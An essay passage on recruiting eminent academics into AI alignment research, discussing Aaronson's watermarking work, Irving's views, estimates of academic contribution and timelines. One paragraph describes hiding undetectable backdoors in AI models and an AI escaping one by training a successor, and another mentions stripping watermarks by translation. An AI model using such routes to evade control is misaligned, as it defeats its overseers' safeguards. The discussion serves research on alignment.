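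The disagreement is partly about how much useful feedback alignment researchers can get in time. In the slides for a talk, *Reform AI Alignment* (2023), Aaronson said that scientists generally need either data or a clear mathematical theory to show them when they are wrong. He thought alignment had had neither until very recently. Experiments on language models now provide data on many questions, and on those questions Yudkowsky's argument is weaker than it would have been ten years ago. His argument is still strong on whether a method that works on today's models would work on a model much smarter than the people supervising it.

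Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, was more hopeful about outsiders in an October 2025 talk, which Edmund Lau wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. He estimated that alignment research had received only a few thousand person-years of work, most of it on a handful of approaches. In theoretical computer science, a single idea has sometimes made a seemingly impossible problem easy. Public-key cryptography, for example, depends on the insight that some calculations are easy to do but hard to reverse. Someone from another discipline might find a similar idea for alignment, because so few people have looked.

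Irving described two possible situations. In one, alignment is like computer security, and a capable AI will find and exploit any gap between what people specified and what they meant. Partial solutions are then dangerous because they create false confidence. In the other, training tolerates some error, and several partial solutions can together produce a safe system. Nobody knows which is closer to reality. Recruiting from many disciplines looks better in the second case, since each newcomer can contribute a piece. In the first, the most useful recruits would probably be cryptographers and others used to thinking about attackers. Irving accepted that all the institute's bets on outsiders might fail, but thought that evidence of how hard alignment is would still help governments decide what to do.

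### Would academic respectability help?

Some people would rather make the whole field respectable than hire a few famous scholars. The essay *The role of academia in AI Safety* argues that publishing in journals would force researchers to offer concrete solutions to concrete problems, and that vague problems may be keeping extraordinary researchers away. One reader suggested that the safety community define the problems and design the tests, and leave most of the solving to academics.

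Others doubted that this would work. One expected that a university given money for a professorship in AI safety would spend it on whatever its professors were already doing, and that they would add "AGI safety" to their CVs. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most things people can.) He thought it better to fund particular projects, which donors can judge directly. He also pointed out that the field's lack of agreed problems and methods was nobody's choice, and that wishing for them wouldn't produce them. He added that academics aren't always better even once a problem is clear, since he thought companies had made much of the progress in mechanistic interpretability.

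Respectability may also attract people who care more about their careers than about the problem. Issawiki's *Is AI safety no longer a scenius?* (2021) recalls that until about 2013 almost everyone who worked on AI safety was a volunteer. The author feared that as AI safety became professional and prestigious, it had stopped being a scenius, a small community whose members make one another more creative. He quoted the writer and physicist Michael Nielsen's observation that people in a crowded field can become more selfish and less willing to share, even if there is more money per person.

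This is one person's impression, and the field grew as it gained prestige, so either the growth or the prestige could explain the change he noticed. Chu and Evans found that crowding harms new ideas, but the effects were worst in fields that publish tens of thousands of papers a year. A few eminent recruits would not crowd AI safety by themselves, though their students and imitators might.

Academics may move into AI safety whether or not anyone recruits them. A doctoral student in Amsterdam predicted this in *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* (2023), reasoning that most researchers work in universities and most research funders are used to paying for academic work. Five faculty members at the student's university had already become interested in the field. The student advised the safety community to turn its most important forum posts into papers, since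 academics mostly read papers, and funders to concentrate on work that academics would neglect.

Several readers thought that would include the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people, because it is hard to get enough publications for a dissertation out of it. One reader guessed that perhaps 0.05% of academic safety research would turn out to be critical, and wanted someone to search for it. In the September 2025 count, about a fifth of full-time technical safety researchers were at universities, but without a similar count from 2023 we can't tell whether the student was right about growth.

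### Academics who contribute without moving

In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Leech, then a doctoral student, tried to estimate how much academics in neighbouring subjects were already contributing. He began with between 84,000 and 103,000 academics working on AI, then estimated the share of their work that would help to control very advanced AI:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

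C is the share of AI research aimed at making systems more capable, and S is the share aimed at making current systems safe. CS is the fraction of capabilities research that also helps with current safety, and SL is the fraction of current safety research that also helps with the long-term problem. Leech then applied an 80% discount because he assumed work aimed at something else would be much less effective than work aimed directly at the problem.

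Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 90,000 academics, C is 80%, S is 5%, and CS and SL are each 10%. The relevant share is (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1) + (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.013, or 1,170 people. The discount reduces this to 234. For comparison, a review of AI safety research published in 2019 covered about 110 researchers, most of them in or close to the dedicated safety community. But if SL is only 1%, the estimate falls from 234 to 23.

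Leech concluded that academics were contributing at least roughly as much to AI safety as the dedicated community, though he warned readers not to trust the averages his model produced. He left out some of academia's advantages, including its access to government money and its senior researchers who can train juniors.

Buck Shlegeris replied that Leech's discount was probably too small. He thought alignment needed people's full attention, and that the dedicated community had done about 70% of the work, weighted by value. In the invented example, if 110 people did 70% of the work, the 1,170 academics did the work of 47 of them, which implies a discount of 96%. Leech had also listed nine academic contributions from two decades. Shlegeris named two from the safety community in the previous year that he considered more significant.

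Both men were guessing, and language models had not yet drawn many academics into alignment. But if Leech was nearly right, showing academics which of the problems they already study matter for safety could be easier than persuading famous ones to change fields.

Goldwasser, the cryptographer who advises the Alignment Project, contributed in this way without leaving her field. In 2022 she and her colleagues argued that someone could hide a backdoor in certain kinds of AI model, so that a secret input changes how the model behaves. Finding the backdoor would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. Aaronson, who considers the paper important, has pointed out that a safety team could use a backdoor to shut down a dangerous AI. But other researchers have found technical problems in the paper, and an AI might escape a backdoor it can't find, for example by training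 a successor without one.

### What happened to people who moved

Aaronson is the best-documented case of an eminent scholar who moved after 2020. He had studied quantum computing for about 20 years when he joined OpenAI on a two-year leave in 2022. According to Colbourn, Aaronson had said that only an irresistible technical problem would get him to work on alignment. Then readers of his blog asked him what would persuade him, and Jan Leike of OpenAI made him an offer.

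In *Theory and AI Alignment*, based on a talk from October 2025, Aaronson writes that OpenAI's alignment team hoped he could apply theorems about how a weak but honest checker can force a much more powerful, untrustworthy system to tell the truth. But these theorems apply only to precise mathematical statements, and nobody knows how to write "this AI will be nice" as one. He still hopes to get something from this approach.

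Aaronson's best-known result from OpenAI is a method for watermarking text. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, using probabilities it has calculated. Aaronson replaced some of the randomness with numbers that look random but depend on a secret key. Anyone with the key can later test whether the words match those numbers more closely than chance would explain. The method doesn't change the probabilities, so it doesn't make the text worse.

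Towards the end of his leave at OpenAI, Aaronson wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that he planned to spend his remaining months there helping to get watermarking deployed. OpenAI never deployed it, partly because it feared that customers would leave for a competitor. Google DeepMind uses a very similar method. People can remove the watermark by asking the model for the text in French and translating it back into English. Other theorists, including one of Aaronson's former undergraduates, are working on more robust versions, and he says their insights go well beyond his own.

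Some alignment researchers have told Aaronson that they want to stop a superintelligence from wiping out humanity, not stop students from cheating on essays. He answers that watermarking raises the deeper question of whether people can mark an AI's output so that it is always recognisable.

After leaving OpenAI, he got a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving to start a group at the University of Texas. By the time of the talk, he still had no systematic answer to what theorists can do for alignment, only a collection of problems where their methods had helped or might help.

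One of these problems, from Christiano, concerns a neural network with 2n inputs, each 0 or 1, that produces n numbers. If its weights are random, each number is negative about half the time, so all n are negative for roughly one input pattern in 2ⁿ. There are 2²ⁿ patterns, so about 2ⁿ of them should give only negative numbers. If none did, that would be an enormous coincidence unless something in the network's structure explained it. Christiano conjectures that every such network can be distinguished from a random one by a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. If the all-negative output represents a catastrophe, evidence of this kind could help show that a network is safe.

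Aaronson and John Dunbar, an undergraduate, have worked out for which random networks the conjecture makes sense, but they haven't settled it. They studied networks that are exponentially wider than they are deep. In these networks, the outputs for different inputs are independent only if the function each unit applies averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The popular ReLU function doesn't meet this condition unless a suitable constant is subtracted from it.

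Aaronson can also be roughly compared with Christiano, who entered AI safety from the same discipline as a junior researcher. Christiano had been Aaronson's undergraduate student at MIT, and went on to a doctorate in quantum computing under Vazirani while working part-time on AI safety. When Aaronson announced his own move, he wrote that he was following in his student's footsteps. Christiano helped to develop learning from human feedback, which has influenced the field far more than anything Aaronson has done in it. This fits Yudkowsky's concession about keen young people. But Christiano has worked on alignment for much longer, and for years as his full-time job, which may explain more of the gap in their influence than eminence does.

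The most prominent recent recruit is Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026. After the ceremony, he announced that he would start a job at OpenAI (Cohen 2026, *The Math Superstar Who’s Terrified of AI*). He had already written a paper classifying the ways AI might kill everyone, and now wanted to apply the formal methods mathematicians use to verify proofs. He thinks the best place to work on AI safety is inside a machine learning laboratory (Nichols 2026, *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*).

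About six weeks later, Tsimerman announced that he was also co-founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and would be its scientific director. The institute will bypass peer review to publish faster, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, so people who hope eminent academics will bring academic standards to AI safety can't count on him to do so. It is too early to judge his safety research.

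There is even less evidence about economists and philosophers. The economic theorists Bergemann and Morris won funding from the Alignment Project, but their award was announced only in February 2026.

AI companies may now find it harder to recruit mathematicians. In September 2026, Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, including himself, who objected that AI companies' goals in mathematics differ from those of mathematicians. But some mathematicians still want to help advance AI safety. A month later, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard and recommended lasting partnerships, guided by mathematicians, to advance AI safety, among other aims (Harvard CMSA, *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI*, 2026). Universities and independent institutes may therefore have more success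 than companies at recruiting mathematicians.

### Making the move easier

Hill and colleagues found that researchers who change subject face a pivot penalty even when they work with new co-authors. But those co-authors may have been as new to the subject as the researchers who moved. The study doesn't show what would happen if an expert guided the newcomer for several years.

The UK AI Security Institute can give its grant winners an expert alignment researcher who will discuss ideas with them throughout the project. An adviser could stop an eminent newcomer from spending a year on the wrong problem, which a co-author who joins only for the final paper can't do. The institute could measure the benefit by assigning advisers to a random half of willing grant winners and asking reviewers to judge the results without knowing who had an adviser.

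Newcomers could also stay closer to their own fields. Irving wants alignment researchers to state problems in the language of each discipline they hope to attract. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's *Computational Complexity Theory* presents complexity theorists with the question of when a weaker supervisor can reliably oversee a more capable AI. Aaronson's experience supports this approach, because watermarking and Christiano's conjecture let him use methods he already knew. But translating a problem can remove its hardest part, so Irving suggests stating what each mathematical version leaves out.

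Recruits may also need to stay longer than a year. If the pivot penalty is mostly temporary, Colbourn's fellowship could end just as its fellows were becoming useful. His two-week retreat is a better idea because it is a cheap way to find out who is interested. Aaronson's current arrangement may also suit other professors, since his grant lets him train doctoral students who can stay in the field after the grant ends.

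Yudkowsky was slightly more hopeful about promising to pay people a lot of money after they produce good work. Funders would then judge finished research, which should be easier than predicting who will do good research. But mostly people who already have a salary could afford to try, including the tenured professors he doubts. Young people with the talent he wants would still need someone to pay them in advance.

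### AI assistants and short deadlines

Hill and colleagues' data end in 2020, before AI assistants could find papers, write code and explain technical terms. Such help should make it quicker to learn a new subject. One reader of Aaronson's talk could barely follow one of its problems, so he asked GPT-5 to explain it, and their discussion got as far as how to build a counterexample. Repeating the pivot study with papers from 2024 onwards would show whether this help has reduced the penalty.

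These assistants may be less help in choosing a problem. If they steer researchers towards established fields, as Evans and his colleagues found, a newcomer who relies on them may end up working on whatever is already popular.

AI has also changed what mathematicians can contribute to AI safety. In their declaration, the medallists accept that language models can now solve major open problems in many areas of mathematics. If models can solve well-defined problems, AI safety has less need for eminent mathematicians' skill at solving them and more need for the ability to define the right problems, which Yudkowsky doubts that prizewinners have.

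On the other hand, mathematicians may now give up less by leaving their field. Tsimerman was so unsure what would become of mathematics that he accepted new graduate students only if they were engaging with AI. The senior scholar in the invented example, who lost 8 units by moving, would now lose less, so eminent people might be more willing to come without an enormous salary.

Eminent scholars may have little time to retrain. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in its November 2026 "Q3.5 Timelines Update" that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed its development. A doctoral student who starts now would not finish by then, and Aaronson was still looking for a systematic approach after more than three years.

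Even so, retraining isn't pointless just because forecasts give human safety research little time, since those forecasts may be wrong. Suppose there is a 60% chance that human safety research will matter for only one more year, and a 40% chance that it will matter for ten. Someone who can start immediately can expect (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 10) = 4.6 useful years. Someone who needs two years to retrain would contribute only in the ten-year case, and can expect 0.4 × 8 = 3.2. The newcomer would have to be about 1.4 times as productive to contribute as much, which is plausible for an exceptional scientist whose skills fit the problem but unlikely for someone hired mainly because they won a prize.

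Eminent scholars need much less retraining to influence governments than to do safety research. The famous names on the 2023 extinction statement attracted attention immediately, although many of the signatories had never done safety research. If the shorter forecasts for advanced AI are right, some of the most eminent recruits may be more useful as advocates than as researchers.
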